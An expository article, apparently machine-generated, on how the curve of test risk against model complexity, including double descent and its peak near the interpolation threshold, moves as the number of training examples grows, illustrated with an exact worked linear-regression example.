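# How the curve of test risk against model complexity changes with sample size

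## Test risk, model complexity and sample size

In supervised learning, a procedure takes examples, each an input paired with an output, and returns a model that predicts the output for new inputs. The model's accuracy depends heavily on the number of examples and on its complexity, roughly the range of patterns it can fit. Textbooks have long drawn error on new data as a U-shaped curve against complexity. Error is high on the left because the models are too simple to fit the pattern, and on the right because they also fit chance patterns in the sample. Since the late 2010s, researchers have paid more attention to another shape, double descent, in which error peaks where the model is just complex enough to fit its training data and then falls a second time.

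Either shape describes the curve for a fixed number of examples. As that number grows, the curve's low point, peak and far end can all move, though not necessarily at the same rate.

### The basic terms, on twenty noisy points

Fitting a polynomial to scattered points can illustrate all the terms used here. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, reproduce a standard picture in which polynomials of several degrees are fitted to 20 points scattered above and below a cubic curve by random noise. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) has a similar exercise that covers every degree from 1 to 50.

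The number of training examples is n, here 20, and the number of fitted parameters is p. A polynomial's parameters are its coefficients, so p is 2 for a straight line, 4 for a cubic and 20 for a polynomial of degree 19.

*Training risk*, which many authors call empirical risk, is the average loss on the training set. With squared error as the loss, it is the mean squared vertical distance from the 20 points to the fitted curve. It cannot rise as the degree goes up, because every cubic is a polynomial of degree 4 whose x⁴ coefficient is zero.

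*Test risk* is the expected loss on new data from the same source. Here, that means generating new points around the same cubic and measuring how far the fitted curve misses them on average. A different draw of 20 training points would have produced a different fitted curve, and Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, point out that results from one training set can differ a lot from what is typical. They therefore also average over all training sets of the given size, and from here on "test risk" means this average.

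The *noise floor* is the lowest test risk that any predictor can reach. Someone who knew the true cubic would still miss new points by the noise, so if the noise has variance 0.25, no method gets a mean squared error below 0.25. Statisticians also call this the Bayes risk, and *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2022) calls it "inherent unpredictability".

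Training risk, unlike test risk, can fall below the noise variance. A polynomial of degree 19 can pass through all 20 points if no two share the same input, which makes its training risk zero. Fitting the training set exactly, including its noise, is called *interpolation*. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2018) states that when there are fewer examples than features (the input variables), some linear predictor has zero training risk, but its average error on new data still cannot be lower than the noise variance.

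As complexity increases, training risk drops below the noise floor well before it reaches zero. The complexity at which this happens is the *noise-floor crossing*, and it can be surprisingly low. A cubic fitted to the 20 points by least squares has exactly the right form, but its training risk averages only 16/20 of the noise variance because its four free coefficients fit some of the noise. In *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, Cheng and Barber (2026) define a fitted model as overfitting when its training risk is substantially below the noise level.

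Fissler and colleagues instead say that a model overfits if some simpler model has a training risk at least as high but a lower test risk. A very large model that interpolates its training data and still predicts better than every simpler model overfits by Cheng and Barber's definition but not by that of Fissler and colleagues. Cheng and Barber don't treat overfitting as necessarily harmful. In the linear models they study, with at least as many parameters as examples, the best possible predictor has to come close to interpolating if the noise is small enough, and has to keep its training risk near the noise level if the noise is large enough. So crossing the noise floor shows that a model has begun to fit noise, but not whether this does any harm.

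### Bias and variance

Test risk above the noise floor has two components, bias and variance, which Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) described for neural network researchers in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. If we draw many training sets of 20 points and fit a polynomial of the same degree to each, *bias* is the gap between the average fit and the true curve. Straight lines fitted to a cubic miss its bends, and averaging a thousand of these lines does not recover them. *Variance* is the scatter of the fits around their average. A polynomial of degree 15 may swing upwards between two points in one sample and downwards in the next.

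With squared error the components add up exactly. At any given input,

expected squared error = (true value − average fit)² + average of (fit − average fit)² + noise variance,

or squared bias plus variance plus noise. The noise term depends neither on the training data nor on the choice of model.

The formula depends on n because the imagined training sets all have n points. A polynomial of degree 9 fitted to 10 points goes through every one of them and oscillates wildly in between, but when fitted to 100 points it stays close to the true curve. The model is just as complex, but each point affects the fit less, so the variance is smaller. Geman and colleagues concluded that very flexible methods need very large training sets, and that on a small one a model of the wrong form can predict better than a flexible model that could represent the truth. How much complexity is too much therefore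 depends on the sample size.

### Test risk as a surface

R(n, p) is the test risk of a model with p parameters fitted to n examples. Plotting R as height over the plane of n and p gives a surface.

A *complexity curve* is a slice of the surface at fixed n, showing test risk against p, while a *learning curve* is a slice at fixed p, showing test risk against n. (In the neural-network literature, "learning curve" often means error against training time instead.) Each point on a complexity curve is a separate model. For neural networks, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes retraining the network at each parameter count, so the network doesn't grow during training.

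A lecture by Abu-Mostafa compares two model complexities at different sample sizes n. He fits polynomials of order 2 and order 10 to the same data, subtracts the test risk of the order-2 fit from that of the order-10 fit, and charts the difference against n and the noise level. Where the difference is positive, the order-2 polynomial is the better choice. Two complexities are too few to trace a curve of test risk against complexity, but the sign of the difference depends on n.

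Viering and Loog plot test risk against both the number of features and the number of examples for a linear classifier. In their plot, the best number of features changes with the number of examples. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) maps test risk in a similar way for small neural networks and for a simplified model of them. Its maps show a ridge of high test risk where the number of examples equals the number of parameters. When the noise is stronger than the signal, another ridge appears where the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions.

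Because the ridge is diagonal, the complexity curve for n = 40 crosses it at p = 40, and the curve for n = 160 crosses it at p = 160. A learning curve at fixed p must also cross the ridge, so more data can make a model worse, as Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep Double Descent*.

The position of the ridge depends on the ratio p/n, which is the essential quantity in several theoretical works that Viering and Loog cite. The position of the low point cannot depend on p/n alone, because the benefit of adding a tenth feature depends on how strongly that feature affects the output, and that is the same whether there are 40 examples or 160. Dividing each curve's horizontal axis by n therefore aligns the ridges but does not make the whole curves coincide.

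Fissler and colleagues list several measures of complexity other than the number of parameters, including the number of leaves in a decision tree and the strength of a penalty on large coefficients, where a weaker penalty means a more complex model. For polynomials and plain linear regression, p is the natural choice.

### Two shapes and five landmarks

The traditional curve of test risk against model complexity is U-shaped. When the model has almost no parameters, the test risk is high, and nearly all of it is bias. As the number of parameters p grows, the risk falls to a minimum, which many authors call the sweet spot, and then rises because variance grows faster than bias shrinks. The traditional drawing ends while the curve is still rising.

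*Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name *double descent*. A double descent curve begins the same way, but test risk rises to a peak near the *interpolation threshold* and then falls again. The interpolation threshold is the smallest complexity at which the training procedure brings training risk to zero. Models below it are *underparameterized* and models above it are *overparameterized*.

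Five landmarks on the complexity curve are worth following as n grows:

- the lowest point of the U;
- the noise-floor crossing, where training risk falls below the lowest achievable test risk;
- the interpolation threshold, where training risk reaches zero;
- the peak of test risk;
- the second low point, somewhere to the right of the peak.

The noise-floor crossing and the threshold are properties of the training risk, while the other three belong to the test risk. The threshold and the peak are listed separately because, although they usually sit close together, their definitions don't require test risk to peak where training risk reaches zero. If test risk keeps falling for as long as the model can be enlarged, the second low point is the right-hand end of the curve rather than a dip. According to Fissler and colleagues, whether the second low point is lower than the first depends on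 the class of models and the distribution of the data.

### The running example

To put numbers on these movements it helps to have one case in which every value is computable. The running example is a linear regression with 1,000 features. Each feature is an independent standard Gaussian variable (mean zero, variance one), and the output is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + noise,

where the j-th squared coefficient is 1/j² and the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.25. The first feature thus has a squared coefficient of 1, the second 1/4, the tenth 1/100. A model with p parameters uses the p strongest features and sets the other coefficients to zero. The comparison is between n = 40 and n = 160 training examples, with p running from 0 to 1,000.

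While p is smaller than n, ordinary least squares determines the coefficients. Once p exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, so the procedure needs a rule for choosing among them. The rule here is to choose the shortest, called the *minimum-norm interpolator*. Lafon and Thomas prove that gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural-network training, arrives at the same vector in linear regression if it starts from zero with a small enough step, which makes the choice less arbitrary.

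The squared coefficients sum to about 1.644. A model with no parameters predicts zero every time, so its test risk is 1.644 + 0.25 = 1.894 whatever the sample size, and the curves for 40 and 160 examples start from the same height. The noise floor of 0.25 is also common to both. Most of the signal sits in the first few features:

| Features in the model (p) | Squared coefficients left out | Share of the signal included |
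|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.644 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.644 | 60.8% |
| 10 | 0.094 | 94.3% |
| 40 | 0.024 | 98.6% |
| 160 | 0.005 | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

A linear model is useful here because its test risk has an exact formula. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives one that holds at every finite n and p. It depends only on n, p, the noise variance, and the sums of squared coefficients inside and outside the model. Breiman and Freedman had earlier derived the risk for the underparameterized side, according to *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026). Neural networks have no comparable formula, so each point on their curves has to be estimated from at least one training run.

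Belkin and colleagues illustrate the formula with 100 features, 40 examples, a noise variance of 1/25, and squared coefficients that shrink in the same 1/j² pattern. The running example needs more features because a model limited to 100 could not interpolate 160 examples, so the right-hand half of the second curve would be missing.

Features like these often have little practical use, as *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) acknowledges, though it uses them for clarity. The order of entry is also unrealistic. Belkin and colleagues call it "prescient" because it assumes that someone knows in advance which features matter most. When they add features in random order, the first dip disappears and test risk rises from the first feature up to the threshold. Entering the strongest features first improves the small models but makes no difference at p =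 1,000, where the model includes every feature.

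## The U-shaped curve and how its lowest point moves with more data

When features enter a model in order of strength, each new one adds less signal than the last, while estimating its coefficient adds about the same amount of error. Test risk starts to rise when this added error outweighs the benefit of the added signal. More training examples reduce the error in estimating every coefficient, so the lowest point of the curve moves to the right, towards models with more features. How far it moves depends on how quickly the signal declines across the remaining features.

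### Approximation error and estimation error

Learning theorists usually explain the U with a split that differs slightly from bias and variance. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, divide the excess risk, which is test risk minus the noise floor, into two parts. The *approximation error* is the excess risk of the best predictor in the class, which someone with unlimited data would choose. The *estimation error* is the rest, and it arises because the sample is finite.

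In the running example both parts have exact formulas. Let t(p) be the omitted signal, the sum of the squared coefficients left out of a model with p features. The best such model uses the true coefficients of its p features and misses everything else, so its approximation error is t(p). The omitted features are independent of the included ones, so for the least-squares fit they act as extra noise and raise the noise variance from σ² = 0.25 to t(p) + σ². For p up to n − 2, the exact formula of Belkin and colleagues is

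test risk = (t(p) + σ²) · (n − 1)/(n − p − 1).

Subtracting σ² and t(p) from the test risk leaves an estimation error of (t(p) + σ²) · p/(n − p − 1). When p is much smaller than n and t(p) is much smaller than σ², this is close to σ²p/n, so each additional coefficient adds about σ²/n to the error.

As the number of features p grows, approximation error falls, estimation error rises, and their sum is U-shaped. Geman and colleagues illustrated this trade-off with recognition experiments on artificial data and handwritten numerals. For least squares, approximation error equals squared bias and estimation error equals variance, because the average of many fits is the best p-feature model. These equalities fail for procedures that shrink coefficients, because the average fit is not the best model in the class.

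Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the theory has theorems about estimation error, but approximation error depends on what one knows about the problem and is only analyzed informally. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that a guarantee of finding nearly the best predictor in a class is of little use if every predictor in the class is bad.

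### Capacity bounds and structural risk minimization

Few models have an exact risk formula. For the others, the classical theory supplies an upper bound, whose typical form Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, gives as follows. With high probability over the draw of the training set, every predictor in the class satisfies

risk on new data < training risk + a term of order √(capacity/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Capacity measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. For two-class problems the standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways, provided the points don't lie on one line, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. In neural networks it grows at least in proportion to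 the number of weights, according to Bartlett and colleagues.

The bound has to hold for every predictor in the class at once because the training procedure chooses one after seeing the data. For a predictor fixed in advance, training risk is an unbiased estimate of risk on new data. But when a predictor is chosen for its low training risk, that risk is usually low partly by chance, and a larger class contains more predictors that could fit the training data well by chance.

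Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, considered two ways of choosing a predictor. Empirical risk minimization picks the predictor with the lowest training risk in a single class. Structural risk minimization takes a sequence of classes of increasing capacity, finds the predictor with the lowest training risk in each, adds a penalty for the class's capacity, and picks the predictor with the smallest total. Training risk falls along the sequence while the penalty rises, so the total is again U-shaped. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the penalties are valid bounds, the chosen predictor's excess risk is at most the smallest value, across the classes, of approximation error plus twice the penalty.

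Because the penalty has n in its denominator, the procedure chooses larger classes as the sample grows. In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991) defined the method as "tuning the capacity of the classifier to the available amount of training data" and applied it to linear classifiers of handwritten digits.

The right side of this U shows an upper bound rising, which can happen while the risk itself stays level or falls. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that finite capacity is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds whatever the data distribution, but a class without the guarantee may still predict well on the distributions that actually occur. Lower bounds have the same limitation. For any method that picks from a class of VC dimension d, some distribution makes the excess risk at least of order √(d/n). That is a good reason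 for caution when one knows nothing about the data, but it doesn't establish that test risk rises on a given problem. In the running example the risk itself does rise, since the risk formula is an equality and not a bound.

The generic bound can also put the low point in the wrong place. Suppose the omitted signal shrinks as p^(−a), with a > 0. The p that minimizes the sum p^(−a) + √(p/n) grows as n^(1/(2a+1)), which is the cube root of n when a = 1. In that case the actual low point, derived below, grows as the square root of n. A penalty of order √(p/n) would therefore select models that are too small, by a factor that grows with n. Sharper bounds exist for squared error, and a penalty proportional to p/n would restore the right growth rate.

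### The growth law

With t(p) = p^(−a) and p much smaller than n, test risk is approximately

σ² + p^(−a) + σ²p/n.

The slope of this expression is zero where a·p^(−a−1) = σ²/n, which rearranges to

p^(a+1) = a·n/σ².

The number of parameters at the lowest point therefore grows as n^(1/(a+1)). This exponent is below 1 for every positive a, so the best number of parameters grows more slowly than the number of examples, n, and shrinks as a fraction of it. The interpolation threshold of least squares is at p = n, so the gap between the lowest point and the threshold widens, both in absolute terms and as a share of n.

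More noise moves the lowest point toward simpler models, the opposite of what more data does. The formula depends on the sample size n and the noise variance σ² only through the ratio n/σ², so quadrupling the noise variance moves the lowest point exactly as far as removing three quarters of the examples.

The law also determines the lowest excess risk. At the low point, estimation error is a times approximation error, so the total excess risk is (1 + a)·p^(−a), which shrinks as n^(−a/(a+1)).

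| Decay of the omitted signal | Growth of the lowest point | Its shift when n quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| p^(−1/2) | n^(2/3) | × 2.52 |
| p^(−1) | n^(1/2) | × 2.00 |
| p^(−2) | n^(1/3) | × 1.59 |
| p^(−3) | n^(1/4) | × 1.41 |

When the signal is spread thinly over many features (small a), adding features keeps helping even in large models, so the low point moves almost in proportion to n. Extra features soon add little if the signal is concentrated. If the omitted signal falls exponentially with p, the low point grows only as the logarithm of n. If it reaches zero at some finite p, as it does for polynomials fitted to a cubic, the low point stops moving there, however large n becomes.

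### The running example below the threshold

The squared coefficients 1/j² leave an omitted signal of about 1/p, so a = 1 and the law predicts a low point near √(n/σ²) = 2√n. That gives 12.6 for 40 examples and 25.3 for 160. The exact formulas give somewhat smaller values:

| p | Omitted signal | Test risk, n = 40 | Test risk, n = 160 | Training risk, n = 40 | Training risk, n = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
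| 0 | 1.644 | 1.894 | 1.894 | 1.894 | 1.894 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.917 | 0.900 | 0.872 | 0.888 |
| 5 | 0.180 | 0.494 | 0.444 | 0.377 | 0.417 |
| 9 | 0.104 | **0.460** | 0.375 | 0.274 | 0.334 |
| 11 | 0.086 | 0.468 | 0.361 | 0.244 | 0.313 |
| 21 | 0.046 | 0.640 | **0.340** | 0.140 | 0.257 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 1.221 | 0.347 | 0.070 | 0.229 |
| 38 | 0.025 | 10.724 | 0.361 | 0.014 | 0.210 |

When the sample grows from 40 to 160 examples, the lowest point moves from p = 9, with a test risk of 0.460, to p = 21, with 0.340. Adding the p-th feature lowers test risk exactly when its squared coefficient is larger than (t(p−1) + σ²)/(n − p). With 40 examples, the ninth feature's squared coefficient is 1/81 = 0.0123, which exceeds the threshold of 0.0118. The tenth feature's is 0.0100, which is too small. With 160 examples, the threshold drops to about 0.0021, and the twenty-first feature is the last to exceed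 it.

The simple law puts the low point at too large a p because it ignores that the omitted signal adds to the noise and that each coefficient adds more risk as p approaches n. Including both effects, with t(p) = 1/p, gives a low point of about p = 9.1 for n = 40 and p = 21.5 for n = 160. The correction is roughly four features at either sample size, so it matters less as n grows. It is also why the low point moves by a factor of 2.3 here instead of 2. Quadrupling the sample again, to 640 examples, would move it to p = 46, a factor of 2.2.

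As predicted, the two errors nearly balance when a = 1. At p = 9 and n = 40, approximation error is 0.104 and estimation error is 0.106. At p = 21 and n = 160, both are within 0.001 of 0.045.

The bottom of the U is also flatter with more data. With 160 examples, every p from 17 to 27 gives a test risk within 1 per cent of the minimum, whereas with 40 only p = 8, 9 and 10 do. An experimenter who estimated these risks from a few training runs could easily misplace the low point by several features. That would do little harm to predictions but would make the growth exponent hard to measure. Large errors raise test risk more when the model has too many features than when it has too few. Keeping the nine-feature model after collecting 160 examples raises test risk from 0.340 to 0.375, while fitting 21 features to only 40 examples raises it from 0.460 to 0.640.

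### The noise-floor crossing

Least squares with p free coefficients can absorb p of the n independent directions in which the noise varies. The expected training risk is therefore

(t(p) + σ²) · (1 − p/n).

With 40 examples, training error first falls below the noise floor of 0.25 at p = 11, where it is 0.244. With 160 examples, it first does so at p = 23, where it is 0.2496. Both crossings come two features after the lowest point of test risk. The gap is also two features with 640 examples, where training error crosses the noise floor at p = 48 and test risk is lowest at p = 46.

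The closeness has a simple algebraic source, though it is a calculation for least squares on independent Gaussian features and not a general theorem. To leading order,

- test risk = noise + approximation error + estimation error;
- training risk = noise + approximation error − estimation error.

Training risk therefore meets the noise floor where the two errors are equal, at p^(a+1) = n/σ². Test risk is lowest where estimation error is a times approximation error, at p^(a+1) = a·n/σ². Both values of p grow as n^(1/(a+1)), but they coincide to leading order only when a = 1. The value that minimizes test risk is a^(1/(a+1)) times the value where training risk meets the noise floor. For a = 1/2 this ratio is 0.63, so the best model is well below the size at which training risk reaches the noise floor. For a = 2 it is 1.26, so the best model is above that size. The ratio never exceeds about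 1.32.

The two landmarks are even less closely connected outside ordinary least squares. In the overparameterized linear models of Cheng and Barber, where the true coefficients come from a smooth prior distribution, the best possible predictor always has an expected training risk below the noise variance. If the signal values at the training inputs are independent and Gaussian under the prior, with the same variance as the noise, this predictor's expected training risk is exactly half the noise variance.

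### Bounds past the crossing

Capacity bounds are affected by whether training risk falls below the noise floor. When it does, test risk exceeds training risk by at least the distance between training risk and the floor, however much data there is. At the low points of the test risk curves in the running example, the gap between the two risks shrinks from 0.186 to 0.084 as n grows from 40 to 160. But along the line p = n/2, training risk approaches 0.125 and test risk approaches 0.5, and the gap never falls below 0.375. Any valid bound on the gap along this line must therefore be at least 0.375 for every n.

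Belkin used this to argue against explanations that rely on bounding the gap between training and test risk. His example starts with a noiseless two-class problem and replaces a fraction q of the labels, in both the training and the test data, with coin flips. The best classifier stays the same, but it now errs on q/2 of the test examples, because half of the coin flips disagree with it. A classifier that interpolates the noisy training labels has zero training risk but must also err on at least q/2 of new examples. A bound on the gap must therefore be at least q/2 to be correct, and below 1/2, the error of random guessing, to be useful. With q = 0.8, it would have to be between 0.4 and 0.5.

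No known general bound is that precise, because logarithmic factors and constants usually exceed the permitted factor of 1.25. More fundamentally, the capacity term would have to change with q, but the usual measures of capacity don't depend on how noisy the labels are. Yet good predictors of this kind exist. In earlier experiments with Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal, Belkin trained kernel machines, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, to interpolate such corrupted labels. With one common similarity function, the Laplace kernel, test error stayed very close to the best achievable error even at q = 0.8.

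The argument depends on the added noise. Researchers had already shown that neural networks with zero training error could predict well, but on nearly noise-free data, a bound that adapts to the sample might still have explained this. Belkin concedes that a "capacity" computed through elaborate manipulation of the data, such as cross-validation (testing on held-out parts of the sample), could reflect the noise level, though it is debatable whether the result would still count as a generalization bound.

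Bartlett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for squared error with a different argument. They consider testing an interpolating model on the training inputs with freshly drawn outputs. The model predicts the old outputs, which differ from the true function by their noise, so its excess risk on this test equals the noise variance for any n. The standard bounds use no information about the input distribution, so they also apply to this test and cannot fall below the noise variance. If the data contain no noise and the true function belongs to the class, classical theory does prove that the risk of the least complex interpolating model approaches zero as n grows.

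These arguments defeat a method of proof. They leave open what a training risk below the noise floor costs in practice, and for linear predictors Ghosh and Belkin (2022), in *A Universal Trade-off Between the Model Size, Test Loss, and Training Loss*, supply a lower bound on that cost. If a training procedure always brings training risk down to τσ² or less, with τ below 1, then its expected excess risk is at least

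σ² · (n/p) · (1 − √τ)².

This bound holds for any algorithm and almost any features, as long as the noise variance is at least σ² everywhere. If a model's training risk is half the noise level, its test risk is at least 0.086σ² above the noise floor when p = n, and at least a tenth of that above it when p = 10n. The bound is loose near p = n, where the actual excess can be far higher. Even so, it implies that a linear model can come close to the noise floor on new data only if its training risk stays near the noise level or it has many more parameters than examples. The two low points of the running example meet the first condition, with training risks of 110 and 103 per cent of σ².

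## The interpolation threshold, where training risk reaches zero

In the running example, least squares on noisy data reaches zero training risk at p = n, so the interpolation threshold quadruples when the sample grows from 40 to 160 examples, while the noise-floor crossing only about doubles. In other models, the threshold can be far from p = n, and it can move while n stays the same.

### Counting equations

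A linear model with p coefficients must satisfy n equations, one per example, to fit n examples exactly. If p is smaller than n and the outputs contain noise, the equations almost never have a solution. At p = n they have exactly one, as long as the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent.

Only the parameters adjusted during training count toward the interpolation threshold. In *Memorizing without overfitting*, Rocks and Mehta (2020) simulated a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights. With 512 training examples of 128 input features each, training error reached zero when the second layer had 512 weights.

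The count also assumes that the data don't already follow the model. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* that a linear model can fit any number of examples whose labels are a linear function of the inputs. Without noise, the 1,000-feature model in the running example would have zero training risk for every n, so even in linear regression the threshold depends partly on the data.

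A network that sorts inputs into K classes usually has K outputs. Squared loss requires a particular number at each output, so n examples give nK equations, and the threshold should be near nK parameters. In the preprint of *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found the threshold there for a network with one hidden layer and 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes. With H hidden units and 784 pixels per image, the network has 785H + 10(H + 1) parameters, which passes 40,000 at 51 hidden units. By the same count, reaching the threshold on ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, would require about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had at the time.

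Belkin and colleagues found the threshold at n features for random Fourier features, a model that uses fixed random waves as its features. This agrees with the nK result because each feature has a separate coefficient for each of the K classes, so n features have nK coefficients.

According to *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026), the second descent in the digit network experiment begins exactly where the method of setting the initial weights changes, so the peak in test risk may be an artifact of that change. However, the same paper finds double descent on CIFAR, another image collection, using one method throughout.

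### Separating two classes

A linear classifier assigns each example a score and predicts the class, +1 or −1, from the score's sign. Its squared loss is zero only if every score equals its label, but its classification error is zero as soon as every score has the right sign, which takes fewer features. Data are *linearly separable* if some choice of coefficients gives every score the right sign.

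Thomas Cover worked out in the 1960s how many features separation takes when the labels are fair coin tosses. Let C(n, p) be the number of ways in which a hyperplane through the origin can split n points in p dimensions, with the points in general position (any p of them linearly independent). Now add another point. Each split of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when a hyperplane making that split can pass through the new point, and forcing it through a given point uses up one dimension. Therefore

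C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1).

Solving this recursion and dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labelings gives the probability that random labels are separable. This equals the probability of getting at most p − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, and it is exactly one half at p = n/2. With 40 examples, the probability of separation rises from 3 per cent at p = 14 to 97 per cent at p = 26. With 160 examples, the same rise occurs between p = 68 and p = 92. The midpoint increases in proportion to n, while the width of the transition grows only as √n.

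Real labels are related to the features, and this lowers the threshold. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, derived its exact position for large samples from the logistic model, in which a weighted sum of Gaussian features sets the probability of each label. If the classes are balanced, the data become separable when p/n exceeds

h = the minimum over t of the average of (tV − Z)₊².

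Here Z is a standard Gaussian variable, V is the standardized weighted sum multiplied by the label, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. At t = 0 the average is 1/2, which is Cover's threshold. When the label usually has the same sign as the weighted sum, V is usually positive, and a negative t brings the average below 1/2. As the signal strengthens, h approaches zero.

Unequal classes lower the threshold too. Candès and Sur put the threshold at p/n = 0.255 when 90 per cent of the labels belong to one class and the features are uninformative. In their simulations with 4,000 examples, no data set was separable when p/n was below 0.24, and all were separable when it was above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to many other models of two-class data and to a wider family of feature distributions.

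Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, found that, in finite samples, the number of features at the threshold is of order n divided by the signal strength. They explain that extra dimensions give more freedom to find a separating hyperplane, and that a strong signal makes the labels agree so well with the true coefficients that those coefficients, or ones close to them, already separate the data.

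A model that omits some informative features has a weaker signal, and the omitted features act as noise, much as in the running example. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020) treated this case in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*. In this setting, each added feature brings the data closer to separability in both of the ways Chardon and colleagues describe. The threshold still lies below p = n/2.

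Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, trained on the same kind of data with squared loss and found the threshold at p = n regardless of signal strength. With 160 examples, a linear classifier reaches zero training risk at p = 160 under squared loss, but below p = 80 under logistic loss, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. Label noise raises the logistic threshold towards 80 but doesn't change the squared-loss threshold.

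Logistic loss is positive for any finite coefficients, so the training risk can approach zero but never reach it. It does so once the data are separable, as gradient descent makes the coefficients ever larger. The direction of the coefficient vector converges to the one that defines the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest examples.

### Quadratic networks

In linear models, the threshold depends at least partly on the number of parameters, p. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network whose number of parameters can grow indefinitely without affecting the threshold. The network has d inputs and m hidden units. Each unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network subtracts a constant from each square and adds up the results. For any m, the network's function is described by a symmetric d × d matrix without negative eigenvalues. If m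 is at least d, the network can represent every such matrix. The matrix has about d²/2 free entries, so the relevant ratio is n/d².

The outputs in the training data come from a second network of the same type, with m* hidden units, plus Gaussian noise. When the noise is very strong, the largest sample that the network can fit approaches d²/4 as d grows. When the noise is close to zero, the limit is

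d² · (1 + 2κ − κ²)/4, where κ = m*/d,

for κ below 1, and d²/2 for κ of 1 or more. With 100 inputs and κ = 0.2, that makes about 2,500 examples under heavy noise and 3,400 under very light noise. Erba and colleagues attribute the shortfall from d²/2 to the ban on negative eigenvalues, which rules out many of the matrices that would otherwise fit.

Suppose such a network has 100 inputs and is trained on 6,000 noisy examples. With 100 hidden units it has 10,000 weights, and with 1,000 hidden units it has 100,000. Neither can interpolate, because the matrix has only 5,050 free entries, so training risk would never reach zero however wide the network was. The number of inputs needed for interpolation grows only as the square root of the sample size n, but changing the number of inputs changes the data as well as the model. These results are for Gaussian inputs and a single hidden layer, and they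 don't carry over directly to the networks people use in practice.

### Effective model complexity

No comparable formula exists for those networks. Nakkiran and colleagues turned the question around and asked how many examples a given training procedure can fit. A procedure T here includes everything that turns a training set into a model: architecture, optimizer, number of steps and any regularization. For a data distribution D and a tolerance ε > 0, its *effective model complexity* (EMC) is

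EMC = the largest n for which the average training error of T on n examples from D is at most ε.

Effective model complexity (EMC) is the largest training set size at which a procedure's average training error is at most ε, where the average is over training sets of that size. If this error rises with the number of examples n, then EMC is at least n exactly when the average training error on n examples is at most ε. The difference between EMC and n is then the number of additional examples the procedure could have fitted. For random Fourier features with squared loss, EMC equals the number of features.

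Nakkiran and colleagues then proposed a hypothesis about neural networks and natural data, in three parts:

- If EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, any change to the procedure that increases EMC lowers test error.
- If EMC is sufficiently larger than n, any such change also lowers test error.
- If EMC is close to n, such a change may lower or raise test error.

### Moving the threshold at a fixed sample size

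Longer training increases effective model complexity (EMC). A network large enough to interpolate starts below the threshold and crosses it during training, so longer training allows smaller networks to reach it. Some networks are too small to interpolate no matter how long they train.

Label noise has the opposite effect. Nakkiran and colleagues gave a share of the training images random wrong labels and kept them throughout training. No visual pattern predicts these labels, so the network has to fit them individually, and the threshold moves towards larger networks. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared correct labels with entirely random ones. With correct labels, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, could fit more images than they had parameters. With random labels they fitted fewer images than parameters, though the number still grew roughly in proportion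 to the parameter count.

Data augmentation also moves the threshold towards larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the training images but kept their labels, including the wrong ones, so the network had to give the same answer for many versions of each image. With both label noise and augmentation, the peak of test error moved along with the threshold.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, fitted more correctly labeled images than gradient descent on the full training set, but this advantage disappeared with random labels. They also found that convolutional networks fitted more data than fully connected networks or vision transformers with the same number of parameters, even when the labels were random. Shrinking the images let a convolutional network fit more of them without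 changing its parameter count.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged the 100 classes of an image collection into fewer classes. This made correctly labeled data easier to fit and randomly labeled data harder to fit. The result for random labels runs against the nK rule, under which fewer classes should always make fitting easier, but that rule concerns squared loss, and they measured classification accuracy.

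### Weaknesses of the definition

Calling EMC a property of the model is odd, because the same network becomes "less complex" when someone corrupts its training labels. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call the measure "capacity" or "flexibility" rather than "complexity". But it must depend on the data to locate the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, do not depend on the true labels and so cannot account for a peak that moves with label noise. Because EMC depends on the data, finding it for a network takes many training runs, and the result holds for only one kind of data.

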